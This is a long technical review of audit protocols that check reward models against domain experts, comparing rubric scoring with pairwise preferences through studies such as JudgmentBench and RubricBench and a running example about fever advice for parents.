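# Hybrid audit protocols that combine expert rubrics with pairwise preferences

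## Rubrics, pairwise preferences and what an audit does with them

A hybrid audit protocol checks a reward model using two kinds of judgement from domain experts. A reward model scores answers, standing in for human judgement while developers train another model, the policy, to write answers that score well. An audit compares the reward model's scores with expert judgements that played no part in its training. The experts can check one answer at a time against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. Or they can say which of two answers to the same prompt is better, which gives a pairwise preference. Hybrid protocols collect both, or use one to guide the other, in the hope that each will catch errors the other misses.

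Few researchers have tested that hope directly. Most of the evidence comes from related activities, such as experts grading language models' work or language models grading each other's.

### What a reward model learns, and from whom

*Users as Annotators* (2025) defines a reward model as a function $r(x, y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number. Developers typically start from a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). They then train the model on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked one as better, and the training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

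The usefulness of a preference label depends a good deal on who gave it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training data also record only the verdict on each pair, not the quality that decided it. Suppose lay users chose between medical answers, and the answers with correct doses also sounded reassuring. A reward model trained on those choices might have learned to value either correct doses or a reassuring tone, because the labels would fit both.

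Lay and expert labels often differ. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians relabelled 7,034 medical pairs from public preference datasets, with three physicians per pair. The physicians matched the original labels, which mostly came from ordinary users, only 60 to 64% of the time. They also disagreed with each other. All three picked the same answer in 55.2% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

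Experts and crowdworkers sometimes disagree even when each group agrees internally. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a general-purpose dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair, and kept only the 2,885 pairs on which each group agreed internally. The two groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Both sets of labels produced the same ranking of the dataset's six models, because the disagreements cancelled out in the averages. Jha conjectures that they would not cancel out for a reward model, which learns from individual pairs, but did not train one to test this.

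Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, checked finished reward models against experts. They asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses derived from the scientists' own recent papers, then converted the ratings into pairs. The best of three leading public reward models agreed with the scientist on 53% of held-out pairs for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty. As a benchmark for how much agreement to expect, the researchers used conference peer review, where two reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time. A reward model they trained on the biologists' ratings reached 62 to 69%, so the experts' preferences were learnable. Judging research ideas is an unusual task for a reward model, and the near-chance agreement may not carry over to, say, medication advice. Still, the results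 show that a high rank on a public leaderboard is poor evidence of how a reward model will perform in a specialist domain.

### What an audit reports

The main result of an audit is an agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reward model and the experts favour the same answer. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) is a typical example. Three general practitioners picked the better candidate answer on each of six dimensions, including accuracy, and the researchers computed how often the models under test picked the same one.

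An agreement rate needs a breakdown beside it, because it depends on the mix of cases. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of clinicians who found harmful or inaccurate answers 0.5% of the time in endocrinology and 89.9% of the time in electrocardiogram reading. Those are failure rates of the language models that wrote the answers, not of a reward model, but the same reasoning applies to agreement rates. A reward model that agrees with experts on 80% of pairs could be wrong about phrasing or about doses in the other 20%. An audit must therefore also report which kinds of answers the reward model gets wrong, and the choice of format matters for this.

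### The two formats

A rubric turns an answer into a score by adding up points. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for misinformation or harmful advice. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the calculation, which in symbols is

$$S(y) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i(y)}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}\right)\right)$$

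Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The denominator counts only the positive points, so a perfect answer scores 1, and the outer functions keep the score between 0 and 1. The expert, or a language model in the expert's place (an LLM judge), fills in the $m_i$ using weights that someone chose earlier to reflect what they thought mattered.

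Pairwise preferences need a different route to a score. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score $s$ and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so a Bradley–Terry score shows only how an answer compares with others, not whether it is good enough. Developers use the formula to train reward models, adjusting $r(x, y)$ to make the choices in the training data as probable as possible. Auditors and benchmark builders also fit it to experts' choices to produce a ranking from many separate comparisons.

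In an invented example used here and in later sections, clinicians are auditing a reward model on answers to parents who ask what to do about a feverish child. Under their rubric, an answer earns one point each for giving the correct dose of medicine, listing the warning signs, and saying where to seek care.

- Answer A meets the first and third criteria, so it scores 2/3. It gives the dose and the place to go but leaves out the warning signs.
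- Answer B meets only the second, so it scores 1/3. The reward model prefers it to A.
- Answer C meets all three and scores 1, but it buries the referral under long text.

The rubric works well for comparing answers A and B. The clinicians can see that the reward model favours B even though B has the lower score, and that B lost points on the dose and on where to seek care. A pairwise preference for A would have exposed the error without explaining it. The rubric works less well for answer C, which gets full marks even though a clinician who pictures a frightened parent skimming the page at two in the morning might well choose A. No criterion covers whether the reader can find the referral, so the rubric has a coverage gap, meaning a quality that matters to experts but that no criterion addresses. The clinician's choice would show that something was wrong with C, but not what it was.

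Protocols that combine rubrics with pairwise preferences follow one of three designs. In the first, rubric-anchored comparison, experts judge a pair of answers with the rubric in view. The annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (2026) did this when they checked pairs that a model had selected by rubric score. In the second, experts choose an answer first and fill in a checklist afterwards. The platform in Elhassan and colleagues' study comes close, since the same clinicians gave a preference and ratings on the same two answers. The third design turns recurring disagreements or missed failures into new rubric items. Lyu and colleagues did something similar when a language model drafted criteria from physicians' preferences and the criteria were then corrected using other physicians' reviews.

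### JudgmentBench: the two formats side by side

*JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset from Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and the legal-AI company Harvey, compares how rubrics and pairwise preferences perform separately when experts use them on commercial legal work. Practising lawyers judged documents written by a language model. The study didn't include a reward model, so it is evidence about the quality of the experts' judgments in an audit, not about how well a reward model would perform.

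The researchers took 30 tasks from a private Harvey collection, 16 transactional and 14 from litigation. One task is to prepare a signing and closing checklist, and another is to identify the weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it. The rubrics range from two to 26 criteria and include deductions for faults such as invented facts.

To compare the formats fairly, the researchers needed an order of quality that came from neither format. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document under an instruction that set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance) to the same level: "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 versions for each task at each level. They deliberately kept the differences modest so that the comparisons would not be trivial. GPT-5.4, acting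 as judge, picked the excellent version over the good one 69% of the time, whereas agreement reached 90% on some of the starker contrasts the researchers rejected.

Fifty-one lawyers took part, with a median of ten years' experience. They alternated between rubric tasks and comparison tasks. On a rubric task, a lawyer scored one document from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer picked a winner from each of the three possible pairs and could not call a tie. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

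| Measure | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the constructed order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks that put "excellent" above "good" | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks that put "good" above "intermediate" | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task, ranked the three levels by Bradley–Terry score or by average rubric score, and compared that ranking with the constructed one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The win rate is the share of individual comparisons in which the document from the higher level came out ahead, with a tie between two rubric scores counting as half.

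The two measures differ mostly because of pooling. About 17 lawyers compared the documents on each task. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling therefore turns modestly accurate individual preferences into a nearly perfect ranking. Rubric scores did not improve in this way, because averaging removes the lawyers' individual errors but cannot fix a rubric that barely separates the levels. The win rates are more relevant to an auditor who can afford only one expert per pair. On that measure, the advantage is 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6), and the preferences are wrong a third of the time, at least by the constructed standard.

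The timings favour preferences too, which matters for an audit's budget, though one rubric evaluation covers a single document and one comparison covers two.

Language models used in place of the lawyers also recovered the constructed order better by comparing documents than by scoring them. This was true of all eight models tested. GPT-5.4's scoring was worse partly because of how it deducted points. On average, it gave excellent documents more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 against 1.9). Dropping the deductions changed little for the human lawyers, but it raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 placed excellent above intermediate from 37% to 83%.

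### How much of the advantage is real

The rubrics performed poorly because they rarely separated better documents from worse ones. When the researchers compared scores criterion by criterion across quality levels, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Where the scores differed, the better document led only slightly more often. For example, excellent documents beat good ones on 13.3% of criterion-level comparisons and lost on 11.1%. Most of the criteria were still relevant. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 items corresponded to one of the six qualities, most often completeness. The scores probably tied because an item such as "mentions the notice period" gives the same point to a memo that only mentions it and one that analyzes it in depth. If so, these rubrics were too coarse for differences of this size, and better ones might have done better.

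The 0.908 is also weaker evidence for the advantage of preferences than it appears, because length was confounded with quality. The higher-quality document was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs, so a person who always picked the longer text would have recovered the order almost perfectly. To test the effect of length, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. The lawyers saw pairs from the first round again, with the excellent document unchanged and the weaker one regenerated to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

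A simple model divides up the effect. Let $L$ be the part of the advantage that goes with length and $Q$ the rest:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Solving the two equations gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about 66% of the preference advantage above chance was associated with length. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. The estimate also assumes that extra length helps the excellent and weaker documents equally, and that regenerating a document changed only its length. With length balanced, the model implies a win rate of 57.0%. This is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

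These results raise the possibility that the comparisons were quick partly because the lawyers used length as a shortcut. A reward model with the same leaning would let a policy raise its score by padding. But the results don't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo may be longer because it covers an exception that the shorter one ignores, and the researchers found no sign that a bigger gap in length made the longer document more attractive.

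Prompting also constructed an order in which all six qualities rose or fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear, or precise but timid. Nagl (2026) objects to this in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, arguing that real answers differ in which issues they treat and that rubrics capture those differences. Nagl adds that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. As a partial remedy, the researchers tested 1,500 pairs in which the qualities varied separately, and comparisons kept their lead, 58% to 45%. GPT-5.4 was the only judge in that experiment, so it doesn't show how lawyers would have judged the pairs.

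The most senior lawyers' choices add to the doubt. Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice preferred the higher-quality document only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The groups are small, but the pattern is worrying for an audit that relies on expertise. It has at least two possible explanations: the senior lawyers read less carefully, or the constructed order does not match what lawyers learn to value through long experience.

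### What each format left on record

JudgmentBench is sound evidence that experts can see differences between whole answers that a reasonable rubric misses, but weaker evidence that those differences were the important ones. For an auditor, the more useful finding may be how little the information in the preferences and the rubric sheets overlaps. The preferences rank the documents without giving reasons, apart from optional comments. The rubric sheets show which required points a document covered and which errors lowered its score, but give little indication of which document a lawyer would rather send to a client. Nagl similarly objects that a ranking alone provides no reasons tied to criteria and no grade that still holds when the set of answers changes.

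The researchers leave combining the formats to future work, and suggest either using the rubric as scaffolding for a comparison or deriving a rubric afterwards from the choices. Their data can support only part of that work because no lawyer used both formats on the same task. The data can show that the lawyers as a group ranked documents differently under the two formats, but not that the same lawyer scored one document higher on a checklist and chose the other, which is the case a hybrid audit most needs to understand. In a fever audit designed the same way, one clinician would choose A over C and a different clinician would give C full marks. Nobody could then tell whether the first clinician had overlooked the referral in C, or had found it and decided that a parent would not.

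## Comparing two answers criterion by criterion

In a rubric-anchored comparison, an expert consults a rubric while choosing between two answers. The aim is to preserve the expert's ability to notice differences between whole answers while recording which criteria those differences fall under. An auditor can ask for a single overall verdict, ask for a verdict on each criterion as well, or use rubric scores to select pairs and ask experts only to confirm the winner. Almost all the evidence on these procedures comes from language models acting as judges. It is good evidence of how the procedures work and where they fail, but weak evidence of how well clinicians or lawyers would carry them out.

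### One verdict with the rubric in view

The simplest procedure has the expert read the rubric before choosing and changes nothing else. In the fever audit, a clinician who follows the rubric will probably pick A, which meets two of the three criteria, over B, which meets one. The auditor still doesn't learn the reason for the choice.

Some evidence suggests that a rubric brings language models' judgments closer to those of experts. For *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of research questions from 75 fields, experts chose between pairs of answers and rated how well each answer covered each rubric item. Language models matched the experts' choices more often when given the rubric than when simply asked which answer was better. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, which is about the highest agreement a model could achieve. However, they had worked with the same rubric items, which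 may have pulled their own choices towards the rubric.

How much a rubric helps depends heavily on who wrote it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs from existing preference datasets. In many of them the worse answer looks better, because it is at least one and a half times as long, has tidier formatting or sounds more confident. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts. Seven language models then judged the pairs. They picked the preferred answer 39 to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47 to 60% with a rubric they had written themselves, and 73 to 85% with the human rubric. One model, Gemini-3-Flash, did better with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric (75%) than with all of its own (58%). The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary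 pairs, since these were hard for a judge who goes by appearances.

The model-written rubrics mostly checked the wrong things. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method generated matched no human criterion. In one prompt, a user asked for Java code to convert database queries from one language to another "to handle all the cases", which is not feasible. The human rubric required an answer to admit this and define which cases it covered. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. Under the model's rubric, an honest answer with limited scope lost to one that claimed to handle everything.

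A similar weakness appears in legal work. For *LegalRewardBench*, five models wrote a short rubric before comparing two answers. Accuracy changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for four of them and fell from 80.7% to 71.8% for the fifth, Kimi-K2.5.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested two small reward models that reason in writing before choosing an answer. They used 300 pairs in which the worse answer was more polished, and had GPT-5 grade a batch of machine-written rubrics for each pair.

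| Rubric shown to the reward model | Accuracy, Tulu3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| One picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| One that GPT-5 graded highly | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| One that GPT-5 graded poorly | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The experiment is partly circular. GPT-5 was told which answer was preferred and graded each rubric partly on how well it distinguished the two answers, so a highly graded rubric was bound to help to some extent. The human criteria in *RubricBench* don't have this problem, because the people who wrote them never saw the answers.

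Kawabata and Sugawara also trained a reward model to label each rubric as helpful or misleading, and to ignore the misleading ones when judging. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, this model's accuracy fell only from 76% to 70%, while an ordinary Qwen3 reward model's fell from 73% to 52%. Auditors could do something similar with little extra effort by letting experts mark a criterion as wrong or irrelevant instead of applying it.

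Agreement among judges would not reveal a bad rubric. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reworded rubrics to make them clearer, without using human ratings. Language models using the new wording agreed more with each other, but they did not agree detectably more with people on any of the three datasets. Experts who share a rubric could likewise agree because they all make the same omission.

### A verdict on each criterion

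An auditor who wants the reasons for an overall verdict can ask the expert to compare the answers on each criterion first. Each comparison has one of four results: A is better, B is better, the two tie, or there isn't enough evidence to judge. The table shows how this would look in the fever audit, with answer C included.

| Criterion | A | B | C | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
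| Gives the correct dose | Met | Not met | Met | A | Tie |
| Lists the warning signs | Not met | Met | Met | B | C |
| Says where to seek care | Met | Not met | Met | A | Tie |

For A and B, the comparison adds little to the separate scores, because exactly one of the two answers meets each criterion. The record becomes useful over many pairs. If the answers the reward model scored higher kept winning on the warning signs and losing on the other criteria, as B does here, the auditor would suspect that the reward model overvalues lists of warning signs. The clinician can also overrule the two-to-one count, for instance because missing the warning signs of meningitis is worse than having to look up a dose.

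The separate scores are much less useful for answers A and C, which tie on two of the three criteria. Ties of this kind are common for a simple mathematical reason. If a share $p$ of all answers meets a yes-or-no criterion, then two answers picked at random tie on it with probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When a criterion is scored yes or no, the probability that two independently chosen answers get the same score is at least one half. For a criterion that 85% of answers meet, it is about 75%, close to the share of ties among the lawyers' scores in JudgmentBench. When the scores tie, a direct comparison can still show which answer meets the criterion better. An expert comparing two answers directly also applies the same standard to both, whereas an expert who scores them on different days may be stricter on one.

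*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) develops this procedure in detail for computer code. The task was to predict which of two programs people had preferred, on a dataset that includes web pages, games and diagrams. A language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, wrote criteria for each pair, about 20 of them by the later stages, and compared the programs under each one. It could see screenshots or program output where these existed. The researchers then added three refinements.

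Their first refinement deals with ties. The model splits a tied criterion into up to two narrower ones, discards any that duplicate or contradict existing criteria, and compares the programs again. If different programs win on the narrower criteria, it keeps both results. In the fever audit, "says where to seek care" could become "names the right place to go" and "puts it where a parent will see it". A and C would still tie on naming the place, but A would win on visibility, so the audit would record the fault in C. Splitting works only if whoever does it thinks of the right distinction.

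To check for order effects, the model next repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and a verdict is kept only if the same program wins both times. Before this step, 44.4% of the criterion verdicts favoured the program shown first and 31.5% the one shown second, compared with 40.3% and 42.0% afterwards. The step removed about a quarter of the verdicts, and 93% of pairs lost at least one. For an audit, it would be better to flag such verdicts than to delete them, because a choice that flips with the order may mean that the two programs are close on that criterion. Auditors could also randomise the order across experts, which takes less of their time than showing every expert each pair twice.

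The last refinement is written guidance about where the judge model and people tend to differ. The researchers collected the judge's choices and reasons on a fifth of the data. They then used one language model to guess why people had voted as they did, and another to summarise the recurring differences, such as qualities the judge repeatedly underrated. Nobody had asked the voters for their reasons, but an audit could ask its experts directly.

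| Method | Agreement with human preference |
|---|---|
| Generated rubric, each answer scored separately, equal weights | 47.5% |
| More elaborate generated rubric, scored separately, best version | 55.0% |
| Single holistic comparison | 60.4% |
| Pairwise verdict on each criterion | 61.8% |
| With tied criteria split | 62.2% |
| With general guidance | 63.6% |
| With order-dependent verdicts removed | 64.6% |
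| With guidance for each type of task (full method) | 66.3% |

The 47.5% is only slightly better than a judge would get by always picking the first program, which people preferred in 45.0% of pairs (they called some of the rest ties). The rows at the top of the table also differ in both the rubrics and the way the verdicts are combined. The fairest comparison keeps the elaborate rubric and lets a language model make the final decision in both cases. Scoring the programs separately then gives 53.3% at best, and comparing them under each criterion gives 61.8%.

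It is less clear that the criteria themselves improve the verdict. They added only 1.4 points over a single holistic judgement, or 1.8 with tied criteria split. When Li and colleagues gave the guidance to the holistic judge without the criteria, it reached 64.4%, a gain of 4.0 points, compared with 5.9 for the full method. On a second dataset, of web development, the criteria without guidance raised agreement more, from 65.0% to 68.0%, and the guidance then added only 0.7 points. The criteria did not change the accuracy of the overall choice by much on either dataset, and their main benefit to an auditor is the record they leave.

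### Whether the record gives the real reasons

That record can be misleading even when the verdict is right. Li and colleagues print one case in full, a request for a program that displays Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The holistic judge chose the plainer of two programs. The full method chose the other, mainly for its coloured output and its treatment of cells at the edge. As printed, the plainer program gives the wrong next state for three of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so it doesn't compute Rule 30. None of the five criteria listed in support of the verdict tests for this. The closest is about applying the rule consistently across all cells. An auditor reading the list would conclude that the losing program needed better presentation.

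A relative verdict can also hide that both answers fail a criterion. In the same case, neither program let a user change its settings while it ran, yet the model awarded that criterion to the winner with high confidence. "B is better on the dose" could similarly mean that B's dose is correct, or that it is dangerous but less so than A's. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defends separate scoring on the related grounds that it shows which criteria each answer met, and the totals can still be compared to produce a preference. An audit can combine the two methods by asking whether each answer meets the criterion and, if both do or both don't, which one handles it better.

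Another advantage of separate scores is that ties are informative. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the pairs and human rubrics from *RubricBench*, with a language model as the judge. Two checklist methods, which tally yes-or-no answers, left about 20% of pairs tied and were right on 88 to 89% of the rest. A method that compares the answers directly under the rubric decided nearly all the pairs and was right on 84% of those. It got more pairs right in total, but its results didn't show which pairs the rubric could not separate. In an expert audit, a checklist tie strongly suggests that a criterion is missing if the expert firmly prefers one of the answers.

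Someone also has to combine the criterion verdicts into an overall choice. Li and colleagues left this to a language model because one large error can outweigh several small advantages. Zhang and colleagues found that models do this badly even with a good rubric. One model noted that an answer lacked a required piece of code, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. When two answers about drinking water met every criterion, another model broke the tie with a criterion of its own. Departing from the rubric is an error for a model instructed to follow it, but an auditor would want to hear about it from a clinician.

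Chen and colleagues fix the method of combination in advance. Before seeing any answers, a language model translates the rubric into a calculation with explicit rules, such as a cap on the total score of any answer that fails on safety. The calculation runs the same way every time, and an auditor can retrace it. On *RubricBench*, the calculation was right on 83.6% of the pairs, against 83.4% for the direct comparison. That gap is smaller than the normal variation between runs, so the fixed rules had no clear effect on accuracy there. An audit could use such rules to compute a winner from the criterion verdicts and record the expert's overall choice separately, so that readers can see any difference between the two that a single blended verdict would hide.

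### Using rubric scores to choose the pairs

Researchers can also save expert time by using rubric scores to choose which pairs the experts compare. *LegalRewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models on Chinese legal tasks, is the clearest example. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. About 30 language models wrote the candidate answers, and another model used the rubric to score most of them from 0 to 100. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10% if the higher-scoring one ranked in the top half. Five master's students in law then spent 560 hours comparing the paired answers, and the researchers kept only the 1,331 pairs on which the student's choice matched the scores.

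In a double-blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, the student annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time and with the automatic scores 80% of the time, counting ties. These rates are fairly high compared with other work. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71% agreement between experts on 5,651 pairs of research reports, with all three experts unanimous on only 58%. The tasks differ, but pairs chosen for clear score gaps should produce more agreement. The students may also have relied on the automatic scores. They agreed with each other most often, 96% of the time, on the long writing tasks, the only ones where the guidelines gave them the scoring model's reasons to consult.

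Keeping only the confirmed pairs makes sense for a benchmark, which needs labels that few people would dispute. In an audit, it removes the cases that matter most. Let $k$ be the share of pairs on which the expert and the rubric agree. A reward model's true agreement with the expert is

$$a = k\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-k)\,a_{\text{dropped}}$$

and the filtered set measures only $a_{\text{kept}}$. Suppose that experts confirm 800 of 1,000 pairs, and that two reward models each agree with the experts on 90% of those 800. On the other 200 pairs, one reward model shares the rubric's blind spots and sides with the rubric every time, while the other agrees with the experts on 180. Their true agreement rates are 72% and 90%, but the filtered audit gives both of them 90%.

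In the fever audit, the pair of A and B would be kept because the rubric and the clinician both favour A. The pair of A and C would be discarded because the clinician's preference for A would contradict C's full marks. Some discarded pairs will reflect mistakes by the expert or the scorer, but identifying them requires examining the pairs. An audit can still use rubric scores to choose pairs, as long as it keeps those on which experts disagree with the rubric and includes some with close scores.

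### Whether a visible rubric narrows what experts notice

A rubric shows experts what to look for, but it may also make them feel free to stop looking once they have checked its criteria. The guidelines for *LegalRewardBench* come close to requiring this. Annotators had to compare the answers primarily by the rubric, and could let a serious professional error outside it decide the comparison only when the two answers were similar under the rubric. An annotator who found such an error in the higher-scoring answer was not clearly allowed to vote against that answer, but could record complaints about the rubric in a notes field.

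Nagl describes a Polish case in which a language model used the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis to grade three machine-written judgments from an exam for the public-procurement appeals board. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three documents are very few, but here the criteria did not stop the human experts from seeing errors that the model missed.

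A rubric could equally broaden what experts notice. A hurried clinician might read answer A, find the dose correct and not notice that the warning signs are missing unless a criterion prompts them to check. The human rubrics in *RubricBench* probably helped models for this reason, by directing them away from length and polish. An experiment would have to test which effect is stronger among experts, and the result probably depends on how complete the rubric is.

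The closest thing to a human trial is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which experts judged paintings on five dimensions, including composition, technique and colour, both by scoring them and by comparing them in pairs. The comparisons were more consistent than the scores on all five. The advantage was largest for the overall judgement and for conception, where a standard is hard to put in writing, and smallest for colour. This is encouraging for comparison under named criteria. But consistent experts can still overlook the same fault, and the study tested comparing against scoring, not judging with a rubric against judging without one.

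Human verdicts on separate criteria may also be less independent than they look. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written survey articles, experts compared articles on outline and on content. The same article won on both 69% of the time. Good systems may be good at both, but the researchers suspect that headings and section titles influenced the judgements of content. If so, an answer's wins on four out of five criteria aren't four independent pieces of evidence.

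No trial has tested the full procedure on experts in a specialist field. Nagl, whose survey of legal grading covers work up to October 2026, rates pairwise comparison as the strongest alternative to rubrics for ranking answers, but lists anchored comparisons with a reason for each criterion as untested. The rubric-anchored format may not outperform grading answers one at a time. In a study of 205 student scripts from four US law-school finals, which Nagl also reviews, GPT-5 did no better when it compared scripts under the professor's rubric than when it graded each script separately with the same rubric.

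Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by randomly assigning clinicians to judge the same pairs with or without the rubric, and planting some faults that no criterion covers. In the fever audit, one answer might meet all three criteria and also suggest aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness in feverish children. If clinicians with the rubric missed the aspirin more often than those without it, auditors would have good reason to ask clinicians to choose between the answers before showing them the rubric.

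## Choosing the better answer first, then filling in a checklist

In a choice-then-checklist audit, an expert reads two answers without seeing the rubric, picks the better one or calls a tie, and writes a sentence explaining why. The auditor then reveals the rubric, and the same expert scores both answers against it. Because the expert chooses first, the rubric can't narrow what they notice while choosing. The procedure also records a preference and rubric scores from the same expert on the same task, which JudgmentBench lacks because each lawyer used only one format on any given task.

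Researchers do not seem to have tried the full procedure with experts auditing a reward model. Medical schools come closest, because their examiners routinely give a student both a checklist score and an overall grade. Research on first impressions, hiring and language-model judges is relevant to parts of the procedure.

### What the auditor learns from each pair

| Outcome | Example from the fever audit | What it suggests |
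|---|---|---|
| Choice and checklist favour the same answer | The clinician chooses A over B, and A scores 2/3 against 1/3 | The rubric covers enough to separate these two answers, and a reward model that prefers B is probably wrong |
| They favour different answers | The clinician chooses A over C, but C scores 3/3 against 2/3 | The rubric lacks a criterion or weights one badly, or the clinician overlooked something |
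| The checklist ties | Two answers score 3/3, but the clinician rejects the one that also suggests aspirin | The choice turned on something outside the rubric, or on a difference of degree that yes-or-no marks miss |
| The choice ties | Only one answer says where to seek care, but the parent is writing from a hospital waiting room | The extra point matters little for this prompt, or the clinician missed the difference |

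If neither answer is preferred and both get the same checklist score, we learn little about the rubric from the pair, but a large gap between the reward model's scores for them would still need explaining.

The conflict over A and C shows why the written reason matters. Suppose the clinician picks A and writes, "C has everything, but I had to hunt for where to go." The auditor knows that the clinician saw the referral in C but thought it was too hard to find, which points to a missing criterion. The checklist also shows that A omits the warning signs, which the clinician's reason doesn't mention. The clinician may have noticed the omission and thought it minor, or may have missed it.

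To help separate these possibilities, the auditor can finish by asking whether the clinician would still choose A after completing the checklist. A clinician who stays with A presumably thinks that layout matters more here than the missing warning signs. One who switches to C probably overlooked the omission at first, though the complaint about layout may still be fair. The audit should keep both the original and final choices, because one pair doesn't provide enough evidence to determine the causes of a conflict.

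Ties on the checklist mean less when the rubric is short. If a share $p$ of answers meets each of $n$ criteria, independently of the others, two random answers get the same total with probability

$$P(\text{same total}) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \left[\binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\right]^2$$

If 85% of answers meet each criterion, two answers will tie 49% of the time with three criteria and 18% of the time with 20. A three-item rubric like the one in the fever audit will therefore produce many ties just because it is short, so an auditor should read the experts' reasons before concluding that a particular criterion is missing.

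### How the first judgement colours the second

An overall impression can influence the marks for separate qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. *JudgmentBench* lists it among the known weaknesses of rubric scoring. Having chosen A, the clinician might deny C the point for saying where to seek care, reasoning that no parent would find that advice. C would then drop to 2/3 and tie with A, and the record would no longer show the conflict.

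Starting with the checklist creates a different problem, because a clinician who has just given C full marks may feel bound to choose it. Either order can make the two judgements agree more often than they would if the expert made them independently, so an audit will tend to undercount conflicts.

Choosing first still has an advantage, because a biased checklist is easier to repair than a biased choice. A second clinician who doesn't know which answer won can check whether C says where to seek care, but nobody can recover what the first clinician would have chosen before seeing the rubric. The auditor should collect all the choices before handing out any checklists, because a clinician who has filled in one will remember the criteria when the next pair of answers about fever comes up.

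Writing down a first impression doesn't seem to stop raters from revising it. In *Implicit versus explicit first impressions in performance-based assessment* (2023), 45 physicians watched six videos of learners whose performance improved, got worse or stayed the same. Twenty-three recorded a first impression before giving their full ratings, and the other 22 gave only the full ratings at the end. In the first group, the average rating fell from 5.94 to 3.02 for learners who got worse and rose from 2.44 to 3.96 for those who improved. The final ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly.

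This is reassuring about recording a choice, but less so about the checklist that follows. The physicians saw new behaviour that contradicted their first impression, whereas a clinician scoring A and C rereads the same words. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

An impression and later marks may match closely because both reflect real quality, so a close match doesn't prove a halo effect. Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022), in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, studied 196 applicants to a medical school in Hamburg. Raters recorded a first impression as each applicant entered the room, then rated the applicant's performance after a five-minute task. The two ratings correlated at 0.49. Each weakly predicted scores in communication exams 18 months later, and using both predicted those scores no better than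 using either alone.

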